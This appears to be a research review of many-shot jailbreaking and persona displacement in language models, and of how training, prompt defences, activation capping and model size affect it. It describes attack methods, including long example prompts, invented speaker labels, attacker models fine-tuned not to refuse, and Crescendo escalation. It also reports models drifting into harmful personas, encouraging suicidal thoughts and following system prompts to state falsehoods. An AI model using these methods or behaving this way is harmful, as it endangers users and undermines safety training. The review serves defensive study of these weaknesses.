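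To test whether the model returns to its assistant persona, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on such facts, then added examples of ordinary assistant answers to the prompt. The examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment in a version trained for two passes over the data, but only 14% in one trained for five. In versions with little training, the first four to eight examples made the Hitler persona more likely, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the training data.

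Beckmann and Butlin cite this work as evidence that a model is hard to bring back once a conversation has moved it into an evil persona. But the recovery figures are for personas trained into the weights, which the prompt doesn't change. An experimenter could use the same materials to test whether a model recovers within a conversation. After the six facts, they could add ordinary assistant answers one at a time and count how many it takes before Llama identifies as Hitler less than half the time.

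## How training and defences move the curve

A defence can retrain the model, add text to the prompt, or edit the model's activations as it writes. Most published tests measure how much a defence reduces the attack success rate at one dose. A larger dose might still work, and the intercept and exponent of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) line help show whether it would.

### Postponing or preventing

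In the earlier illustration of the power law, C was 8, α was 0.5 and K was 0. Training could change the curve in several ways that look the same at 16 examples. It could double C, halve α, or raise the floor K to 2.67 (with C cut to 5.33, so that the NLL after one example is still 8). These are the resulting probabilities of the unwanted answer:

| Examples | No extra training | Higher intercept | Lower exponent | Higher floor |
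|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% | 6% |

A tester who stopped at 16 examples would rate the three kinds of training equally. Raising the intercept only postpones displacement, because when the floor, K, is 0, the NLL eventually falls below any target. Lowering the exponent postpones it for longer. To prevent displacement at any number of examples, training has to reduce the exponent to zero or raise the floor. In this illustration, the higher floor keeps the probability below 7% however many examples the prompt contains.

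An attacker can also undo a rise in the intercept. Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with an unrelated jailbreaking technique and found that harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. If such a technique halves C, it cancels out training that doubled C.

### Ordinary and targeted training

Anil and colleagues tested which of these changes post-training makes by measuring the NLL line at several stages of training, using insults and requests for help with deception. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. Training therefore made the unwanted replies less likely when the prompt contained only a few examples, but each doubling of the examples still reduced the NLL by about the same proportion.

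The rise was especially large during reinforcement learning, and some of it might have been unrelated to safety. Reinforcement learning can make a model's predictions more confident, which lowers the probability of any unusual wording. To test this explanation, the team recalculated Claude 2.0's probabilities at different temperatures, a setting that makes predictions more or less confident. Even the best temperature lowered the line by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

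The team then fine-tuned a model specifically to resist many-shot jailbreaking. The training prompts had 1 to 10 examples, covering every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and the final answer was always harmless. They tested the model with up to 30 examples. After about a billion tokens of training, the intercept for harmful answers had risen, but the slope had hardly changed.

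The same training did flatten the line for harmless answers. Adding harmless examples no longer made such answers more likely, presumably because the model already gave them without examples. The training changed the model's default answer but didn't stop it from learning from harmful examples.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The team started from an early version of Claude Instant, another Anthropic model of the time, and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples. The training penalized harmful replies. The intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix. The team also saw no significant change in K.

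These experiments used models from 2023 and short training prompts. Anil and colleagues do not rule out that a different kind of training could work better.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their Bayesian law, which they fitted to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned model had a lower prior on harmful compliance and on three unwanted personalities. But with enough examples, the law's predicted probability of the demonstrated behaviour approached 1 for both models. They conclude that tuning made the unwanted behaviours less likely at the start but did not remove them from the model.

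Under this law, lowering the prior adds little protection. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the demonstrated behaviour reached even odds after 18 examples when its prior was one in a thousand. Cutting the prior to one in ten thousand adds only six examples, and so does each further tenfold cut. Under the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples needed. The two laws therefore give very different estimates of how much longer a prompt has to be after training.

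The law predicts saturation whenever the demonstrated behaviour explains the examples better than the alternative does, because its probability for that behaviour then approaches 1. The informative result is that saturation happened within prompts the model could take in. Even then, harmful answers become common only if the ceiling P₁ is high. The personality questions are stronger evidence than HarmBench, where the law fits poorly. HarmBench was also the only task on which the tuned model did not learn better from examples than the base model.

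In small networks trained on artificial data, heavier training can lower a behaviour's ceiling as well as its prior. Arora and colleagues trained such networks on five random processes, then fine-tuned them on one of the five. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to that process. The ceiling for the other four also fell, because the networks became worse at predicting them.

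Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed more of what the networks had learned but also made them worse at the favoured process. The team suggests that developers may use too little computation for instruction tuning, compared with pre-training, to remove a behaviour this way.

### Training that flattened the line

Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning can change the slope. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot prompts where the assistant finally breaks the pattern by refusing or answering politely. The table shows the share of replies that two judges rated inappropriate after 48 in-context examples (28 for the third set of requests). The last column shows how much the logarithm of the NLL changes each time the number of in-context examples doubles, so zero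 means a flat line.

| Test | Before training | After training | Slope after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96–97% | 0–3% | 0.001 |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 1% | 0.010 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 4% | 0.002 |

After training, the slope was significantly flatter in all four tests. In three of them, adding more examples no longer made the unwanted answers more likely.

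On the first set of harmful requests, the line still fell. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the trained model would begin to comply at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, but Llama 3.1 8B can take 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues used prompts that long. The training may therefore have only postponed displacement for these requests.

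Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one because of the speaker labels in their training data. In half of the many-shot prompts, the invented conversation was inside a single user message, with made-up labels for the two speakers. Without these prompts, the benefits of training did not extend beyond the training data. The model may have learned from the made-up labels to distinguish its own earlier turns from text that imitates them.

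The length of the training prompts could also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48. Two of their four tests used question sets that were absent from the training data, so the protection carried over to new content, but they didn't test whether it carries over to prompts longer than those used in training.

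Even without training, forcing attackers to invent their own labels offered some protection. A company that hosts a model can do this by stripping the standard labels from users' messages. With invented labels, the untrained model gave inappropriate replies at most 1% of the time on harmful requests, but 54% to 73% of the time on insults. Stripping the labels may protect only weak models. Claude 2.0 had insulted users more readily when the labels were unfamiliar, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B didn't recognize the invented ones as labels.

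Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the training had damaged useful in-context learning. They used a puzzle in which the model had to work out from examples alone that it should label digits as odd or even. The trained model did as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests, and its score on a general conversation test did not change significantly.

However, the puzzle is a narrow test, and the training data included number sequences specifically to preserve this ability. A harder test would be whether the model can still pick up a harmless persona or an unusual tone from examples, which is much closer to what the training suppressed.

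In long, harmless conversations, two judges comparing replies side by side preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. When replies were judged one at a time, the trained model's were just as appropriate as the original's.

### Text added to the prompt

Developers can also add text to the prompt without retraining the model. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0. One put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the many-shot prompt. The other put a warning before the prompt and a short reminder after the final question. With 205 harmful examples, the refusals reduced the rate of harmful replies from 61% to 54%, while the warning and reminder reduced it to 2%. These changes lowered the log-odds of a harmful reply by about 0.3 and 4.3 respectively.

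(The paper's main text gives these rates for deception, while its appendix describes a mix of all four categories. The mix seems more likely, since deception alone had reached 73% at 205 examples in the main experiment.)

The warning stayed effective at every prompt length tested, from 8 to 205 examples. Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning also made Claude 2.0 less helpful with ordinary requests.

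The position of the added text probably explains much of the difference. In May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, placed a single harmful question and its refusal at different points in the prompt. These are attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for HarmBench requests:

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot prompt, 32 examples | Crescendo |
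|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the final question | 4.2% | 0.0% |

One refusal did about as little at the start of the prompt as the 20 that Anil's team had placed there, but it removed nearly all of the effect when placed at the end. Dai and Patel also found, in experiments with mixed examples, that the most recent ones had more influence.

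Chen and colleagues then increased the number of harmful examples from 32 to 256. With the refusal at the end, success rates stayed at or below 4.2% on all four models tested. The result for Qwen2.5 7B is the most informative, because its rate without the refusal rose from 22.0% to 39.5% over the same range. A flat rate with the refusal is less informative for Llama, because its rate without the refusal peaked at 64 examples.

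The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because the paper gives the same undefended rates for different numbers of examples. Llama's 63.5% appears for both 32 and 64 examples, and Qwen's 39.5% for both 32 and 256. The team measured success rates, not NLL, so the defended models' NLL could still be falling without yet affecting the success rates.

The refusal made Llama only slightly less useful. Its average score on seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. MUSE, a form of safety fine-tuning, reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama to 25% but raised those two refusal rates to 28% and 17%.

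Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing examples to fine-tuning. As they went from 1 harmful example to 16, the model's activations for the same harmful question moved step by step from the region of harmful prompts towards that of harmless ones. They argue that the examples act like small training updates, which the refusal counteracts:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

Here Z(x) is the activation for the question x, and the two terms are the shifts due to the harmful examples and to the refusal.

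This account has gaps. The formula for the first term averages over the examples instead of adding them up, so as written it doesn't explain why more examples have a larger effect. Llama and Qwen compute the activations for each token only from that token and the text before it, so a refusal that comes after the question can't change the question's activations, only those of later text. The refusal may work simply because it is the last text before the model's reply.

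Added text can also change how a model treats the harmful content. To defend against prompts that ask the model to continue in the manner of reckless advice, Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the advice as untrusted evidence. The message reduced the share of broadly misaligned replies from 40–56%, depending on the subject and the wording of the attack, to zero in all four tests, each with 105 replies.

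Zero out of 105 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The judge had missed many misaligned replies in related experiments, but a human rater found no misaligned replies in the sample of defended ones. The model could still use facts that appeared only in the marked text. Liu and colleagues did not try attacks optimized against the message or spread over several turns. The message changes both the apparent source of the text and the priority of the instructions, so the test can't show which matters.

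### A minimum position on the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues developed a defence that edits activations, called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is 3, the formula adds 2v, which moves the position up to 5. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in both cases.

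The team chose τ from the positions of 912,000 replies, some by the default assistant and some in roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was close to the average position of the assistant's replies, so the cap probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly. The team capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, because the cap had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect.

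Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts with persona instructions. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also prevented the harmful replies in the simulated conversation where Llama had drifted into encouraging suicidal thoughts.

After a cut of that size, more than a quarter of the replies would still be harmful, since the same kind of instructions had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. The team also chose the best settings using the same benchmarks on which it reports its results, which tends to make a method look somewhat better than it is.

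Capping limits how far any prompt can move a model along the axis, so it prevents displacement in that direction instead of delaying it. A model can still give harmful answers without moving along the axis, either by complying as the assistant or by taking on a crueller character at the same point on the axis. Measuring the rate of harmful answers under a cap as the number of examples grows would show how much this matters.

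### Current models

Developers' reports provide some evidence on newer models, though in less detail. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. In multi-turn conversations, it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although some of its replies to users who needed advice on reducing harm were longer and more detailed than is desirable. It gave fewer failed or borderline replies than Opus 4.8 in a new set of multi-turn tests about elections.

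Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, improved how both models handled harmful requests, in single messages and in longer conversations. This fits the earlier results with warnings and system messages. But a model that gives weight to system prompts can also follow bad ones. When the harm seemed low, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to state falsehoods.

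The summaries of these reports compare each model with its predecessors and don't give success rates by number of turns. Two models with equal multi-turn results could have quite different curves, since one could start low and rise steeply while the other starts higher and rises more gently. The results for Mythos 5.1 hint at a higher start and a gentler rise, but the single-turn and multi-turn tests may have used requests of different difficulty. The report's long-context section tests ability, not safety.

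Results also depend on which version of a model the testers used. Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 but adds safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user without making the model less likely to produce it. Success rates measured on Fable 5.1 therefore reflect both the model and its safeguards, and could stay low even if the assistant persona were easy to displace.

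## Do larger models hold their persona more firmly or less?

Larger models tend to learn faster from examples in a prompt, including bad ones, which could make their assistant persona easier to displace. They may also be better at recognizing harmful requests and may gain more from training to refuse them, which could make the persona harder to displace. Researchers have found evidence for both, mostly in models from 2023 to 2025. Among 2026 models, differences between developers seem larger than any measured effect of size.

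### What counts as large, and what counts as firm

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. This number can be ambiguous. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, has about 141 billion parameters but uses only about 39 billion for each token.

A model's size is also different from its capability, which researchers measure with test scores, and from its generation. Llama 2 70B, from 2023, has nearly eight times as many parameters as Qwen3.5 9B, from 2026, but is probably less capable. Newer models also differ from older ones in their training data and post-training, so comparing an old small model with a new large one doesn't isolate the effect of size.

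"Firmness" also needs a careful definition, because a model could start very far from the unwanted behaviour (a high intercept) and still move towards it quickly (a large exponent). An attacker's success rate depends on both, as well as on the attacker's skill and number of attempts.

### Steeper curves in larger models

The main many-shot evidence comes from models of several sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues fitted a power law to each size and found that larger models had larger exponents and generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of the unwanted answer.

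Comparing models from a single family removes many differences in training. However, the published plot labels the sizes only from "tiny" to "huge", so it shows the direction of the trend but not how much the exponent grows with each doubling of parameters. The models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a newer family.

On some harmless tasks, larger models did not learn faster. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues tried a single formula that covers every size:

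NLL(n, N) = A·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + B·(1 + N/N₀)^(−β)

Here n is the number of examples, N is the number of parameters, and the other six letters are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as examples accumulate, and the second is a floor that gets lower as models get larger. This formula fitted the results on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On both, larger models gave better answers, but the examples helped models of every size at the same rate.

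The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so the team had to fit each model size separately. The effect of examples on these personality questions, the relevant ones here, therefore changed in some way with model size.

A lower floor is easy to mistake for a larger exponent. Suppose two models both have C = 2 and α = 0.5, but the smaller one has a floor of 1 and the larger one a floor of 0. Between 1 example and 64, the NLL falls from 3 to 1.25 in the smaller model and from 2 to 0.25 in the larger. Straight lines through these points on logarithmic axes have slopes of 0.21 and 0.5, although the true exponents are equal. Exponents can be compared reliably across model sizes only if the fit also estimates the floor.

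Two later studies used other kinds of pressure and also found larger models easier to displace in some conditions. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) reports that larger models took fewer examples to displace but were more likely to refuse when a prompt contained too many. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), the experimenters inserted a harmful request into a model's reasoning while it was answering a harmless question. The smallest model in each family was the most likely to keep answering the original question. Perhaps small models resist some kinds of pressure because they use less of the information in their context.

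### Identity drift in conversation

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, looked for an effect of model size in ordinary conversation. They had two copies of the same model discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death, which psychologists had devised to bring strangers closer together. They ran 20 conversations for each of nine models, without assigning any model a persona.

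After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the model filled in 14 psychological questionnaires with the conversation so far in its context. The questionnaires gave scores on 40 traits. Choi and colleagues counted a trait as stable if its score showed no statistically significant change between the three measurements:

| Model | Personality (12 traits) | Relationships and interests (17) | Motivation and emotion (11) | All (40) |
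|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 15 | 4 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 16 | 4 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 9 | 3 | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 11 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more. In all three open families, the smallest model had the largest number of stable traits. But the trend is less regular than that conclusion suggests. In Llama, the number of stable traits fell from 23 to 6 between 8 and 70 billion parameters, then stayed about the same up to 405 billion. Most of the decline was in relationships and interests. The number of stable personality traits did not change between the 8B and 70B Llama models, between the two Mixtral models, or between the two Qwen models.

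A more serious problem is that the study first measured the models after twelve themes. It has no record of what they were like before the conversation, so it can only show how much they changed after that first measurement. A model that abandoned the assistant persona in its first reply and then stayed in its new character would count as stable.

In the conversations, the small models often answered that they were AI systems, or explained a concept such as friendship instead of talking about themselves. The larger ones invented memories, regrets and relatives. Choi and colleagues suggest that these inventions caused the drift, because they stayed in the context and the model treated them as facts about itself. The small models may have seemed stable mainly because they didn't take part in the exercise.

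This observation is more useful than the counts for understanding the assistant persona. It suggests that the small models kept identifying as AIs when asked questions that led the larger ones to speak as people. Still, the larger models may have been willing to play along with personal questions because of how developers trained them, and the study doesn't separate the effects of training and size.

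The counts also depend heavily on the prompt. When Choi and colleagues assigned personas to Llama 3.1 405B, its number of stable traits rose from 7 to 10 or 16, depending on the type of persona. The larger increase, nine traits, exceeds the four-trait difference between the two sizes of Qwen.

### Does post-training work better on larger models?

If larger models learn faster from bad examples, post-training could compensate by making the unwanted behaviour less likely to begin with. Whether it does depends partly on how much post-training a larger model needs.

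In experiments on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that larger networks needed more fine-tuning to shift their prior to the favoured process. The ceilings for the other four processes, however, changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. If chatbots behaved like this, a large model would have a stronger tendency to fall back on other characters than a small model given the same post-training.

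The networks were tiny, though, with 8 to 114 million parameters. Those with fewer than three layers did not learn from examples at all, so only the sizes from 22 to 114 million can be usefully compared. Arora and colleagues also gave every size about the same amount of pre-training computation, so the smallest network made 80 passes over the data and the largest made 5. That gap could explain some of the difference between sizes.

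Evidence from larger models mostly suggests that resistance to attacks increases with size. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests. Before any attack, the smallest model refused about 56% and the largest about 98%. The team then added short strings, found by automated search, to requests that a model had refused. The success rate of these attacks fell steadily as the models got larger.

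Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. In most of their experiments, Howe and colleagues turned base models into classifiers that sort texts into two groups, then measured how often adding a string to a correctly classified text made the model mislabel it. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% on a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters to below 20% on one with about 12 billion. On spam detection, it was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Howe and colleagues think the Qwen2.5 chat models followed a clearer trend because of their safety training. That is plausible, but the chat models were also tested on a different task, answering requests rather than classifying texts.

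The classifiers were then trained on attacked texts. The larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds, although each round took more computation. They kept any lead they had started with but did not extend it.

Arora and colleagues' larger networks needed more training, while Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers needed less. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because fine-tuning on a preferred behaviour differs from training on attacks. The classifiers are probably the better guide to chatbots, since they were trained on real text and covered a much wider range of sizes. But a classifier has no persona, and a string that makes a chatbot comply may not change its persona.

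Training also gave models of every size less protection when the attack changed. Among classifiers trained on attack strings at the end of a text, the larger ones resisted strings placed slightly earlier better than the smaller ones did, but no size reliably resisted strings at the beginning. A large model that has learned to resist one form of pressure may therefore still fail under another.

### The gap between attacker and target

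In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) included the attacker's ability in their measurements. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 models as targets. The attackers used four published methods, including Crescendo, on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts produced a harmful reply.

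Safety-trained models usually refuse to help with such attacks, so the team fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse, then used them as attackers. It measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose towards about 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and fell quickly above that. An S-shaped curve explained 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83), but only after the team left out four early Llama models.

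Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as a difference in log-odds:

δ = log(a/(1 − a)) − log(t/(1 − t))

Here a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t is the target's. For each target, they fitted a straight line to the log-odds of success against δ. The median slope was 1.73. Suppose an attacker that scores 62% succeeds half the time against a target with the same score. Against a target that scores 80%, δ is −0.9, and the median slope gives an expected success rate of about 17%.

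That calculation assumes that only the capability gap between attacker and target matters. The slope for each target comes from changing the attacker while the target stays the same, so it shows that more capable attackers succeed more often, but not whether more capable targets resist better. Testing that requires comparing different targets, which also differ in their safety training. Newer models tend to have higher scores and may also have had more thorough safety training. The team had no measure of that training because developers rarely disclose how much they do.

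The four excluded models, Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 8B, were all much harder to attack than their scores predicted. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained to resist attacks. The Llama 2 models were all resistant despite a tenfold range in size, which suggests that their shared training mattered more than their size. Later Llama models, which are more capable, followed the general trend.

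The curve for Qwen2.5 targets also fitted closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that the team had not used to draw it, which supports the gap as a predictor. Those models were among the most capable of early 2025. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will succeed less and less as models improve. They assume a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and small differences near the top of the scale have a large effect on the gap. A rise from 90% to 95% widens it about as much as a rise from 62% to 78%, so a few errors in the test's answer key could noticeably change the forecast.

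The gap also helps interpret older results on escalation. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4, a very capable attacker for its time. With weaker attackers and the same number of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than two single-message methods.

A success rate over 25 attempts is a poor measure of how far any one prompt moved the model, and the judge checked only for harmful content, not a change of identity. The capability gap also doesn't apply to a fixed prompt, because a prompt with 128 examples, once written, is the same whatever the writer's ability. Larger models could therefore be both easier to displace with a fixed set of examples and harder to talk into a harmful answer.

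### When the curves cross

Larger models could even be both harder and easier to displace with the same examples, depending on how many there are. Suppose that a small model has C = 4 and α = 0.2 in the power law, and a large one has C = 8 and α = 0.4. The unwanted answer is one word, and K is 0 for both. In the large model, that answer starts out much less likely, but examples take effect faster:

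| Examples | NLL, small model | NLL, large model | Probability, small model | Probability, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 32 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 14% | 14% |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 27% | 42% |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 61% |

The curves meet at 32 examples. The large model is harder to displace than the small one below that number and easier above it, so a tester using 4 examples would rank the two models in the opposite order from a tester using 256. The unwanted answer becomes more likely than not after about 450 examples for the large model and about 6,400 for the small one.

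In general, two such curves meet at

n = (C_large/C_small)^(1/(α_large − α_small))

A small error in the exponents can move this point a long way. If they differed by 0.1 instead of 0.2, the curves would meet at 1,024 examples. With a short context window, a tester might then never see the large model become easier to displace than the small one.

The example shows that the evidence on both sides could be correct, not that real models behave this way. Anil and colleagues found that larger models generally needed fewer examples, and they do not describe a crossing. Larger Qwen2.5 models refuse more often, which suggests a higher starting point, but that result comes from a different model family and a different measure. Nobody seems to have measured both the intercept and the exponent across the sizes of a recent model family.

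### Models of 2026

Studies from 2026 compare many models but rarely several sizes of the same one. Liu and colleagues gave models eight examples in which the assistant had offered reckless investment advice or stated false beliefs, then asked mostly unrelated questions. These are the shares of replies that were broadly misaligned:

| Model | Replies per subject | Investments | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
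| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 41% | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 | 128 | 11% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 128 | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros are not conclusive, because each comes from only 32 replies. A model with a true rate of 6%, like that of Kimi K2.5 on false beliefs, would still give no misaligned replies in a sample that size about one time in eight. At 11%, like Grok 4.1 on investments, this would happen about one time in forty. Each of the 16 questions appeared twice, which makes a sample with no misaligned replies somewhat more likely. The results clearly separate the last three models from Gemini on investments, but not from Kimi.

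Capability probably doesn't explain the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the OpenAI and Anthropic models, because all of them were highly capable. The companies don't publish the models' parameter counts, so outsiders can't directly test whether size matters.

Differences in training seem a more likely explanation than size. For example, when a harmful pattern came from a tool, Grok mostly ignored an instruction to continue it, while Gemini complied. Models probably learn in training how much weight to give text from different sources. But these models also differ in data and architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison which part of their development matters.

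Resistance in this test may not extend to other kinds of pressure. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers more often as they added adversarially altered examples. GPT-5.5 is a later version and the test was different, so 64 replies are not enough to conclude that OpenAI's models no longer respond to bad examples.

Liu and colleagues compared sizes within one older family, Qwen2.5. After eight examples of reckless investment advice, the share of misaligned replies was 2.7% in the 7B model and zero in the 14B, 32B and 72B models. The 7B model had nearly the same rate, 2.0%, when it read the advice as documents. These results can't show whether size matters, because the rates were close to zero throughout. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a misaligned answer might still have differed greatly between the models.

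Li, Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of a newer family, Qwen3.5, on which persona instructions had a large enough effect to compare them. The average attack success rate was only about four percentage points higher on the 27B model than on the 9B model, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

*ContextEcho* makes the widest comparison of current models, covering 23 from ten organizations. On the judge's scale of 0 to 3, their assistant scores ranged from 0.83 points lower to 0.15 points higher after a long coding session than after filler text. Neither a model's family nor its reasoning tier predicted this change well. If a developer's overall approach to training determined persona drift, models from the same family should have changed by similar amounts, so the relevant differences may lie in the post-training of individual models. However, the comparison used a single session,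 and some models might rank differently after another.

### What a controlled test would need

To isolate the effect of parameter count, researchers would need models of several sizes with the same pre-training data and comparable post-training. They would also need to define "comparable". One option is to post-train every model on the same examples and measure how unlikely the unwanted answer becomes in each. That would test whether larger models gain more from post-training, as Howe and colleagues' results suggest, or less, as Arora and colleagues' results suggest.

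The other option is to train the models until they are all equally unlikely to give the unwanted answer when the prompt contains no examples. Any difference in how many examples it takes to displace them would then come from how fast the examples take effect.

Researchers should give every model the same prompts, first with no examples and then with a number that doubles each time. They should record the negative log-likelihood of fixed answers, estimate both the floor and the exponent, and keep a separate curve for each question. They should also ask questions about identity, because a larger model might become more willing to comply while still calling itself an AI.

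A control experiment should have the same models learn a harmless task from examples. If the exponent doubled between the smallest and largest model on both the personality questions and the harmless task, the larger model would be a faster learner in general, with no special weakness in its persona. If the exponent grew only on the personality questions, that would be better evidence that the larger model holds its persona less firmly.

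Attacks by another model need a separate experiment, in which targets of every size should face the same attacker, with the same number of turns and retries. Researchers could also record the attacker's messages and replay them to every target, to separate the attacker's ability to adapt from the target's response. A message that works on one model may not work on another, so the recordings should come from attacks on targets of several sizes.

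The existing Pythia models meet some of these requirements. They come in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pre-trained on the same public data. But they are base models, so researchers would have to do the post-training themselves. The models' 2,048-token context window would also hold only about 50 short personality questions.

Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with post-trained versions and much longer context windows. Its training data is not public, but Howe and colleagues suspect that it includes text written by larger models and that this made the sizes more alike. A weak effect of size in Qwen2.5 could therefore mean that the small models learned from larger ones.
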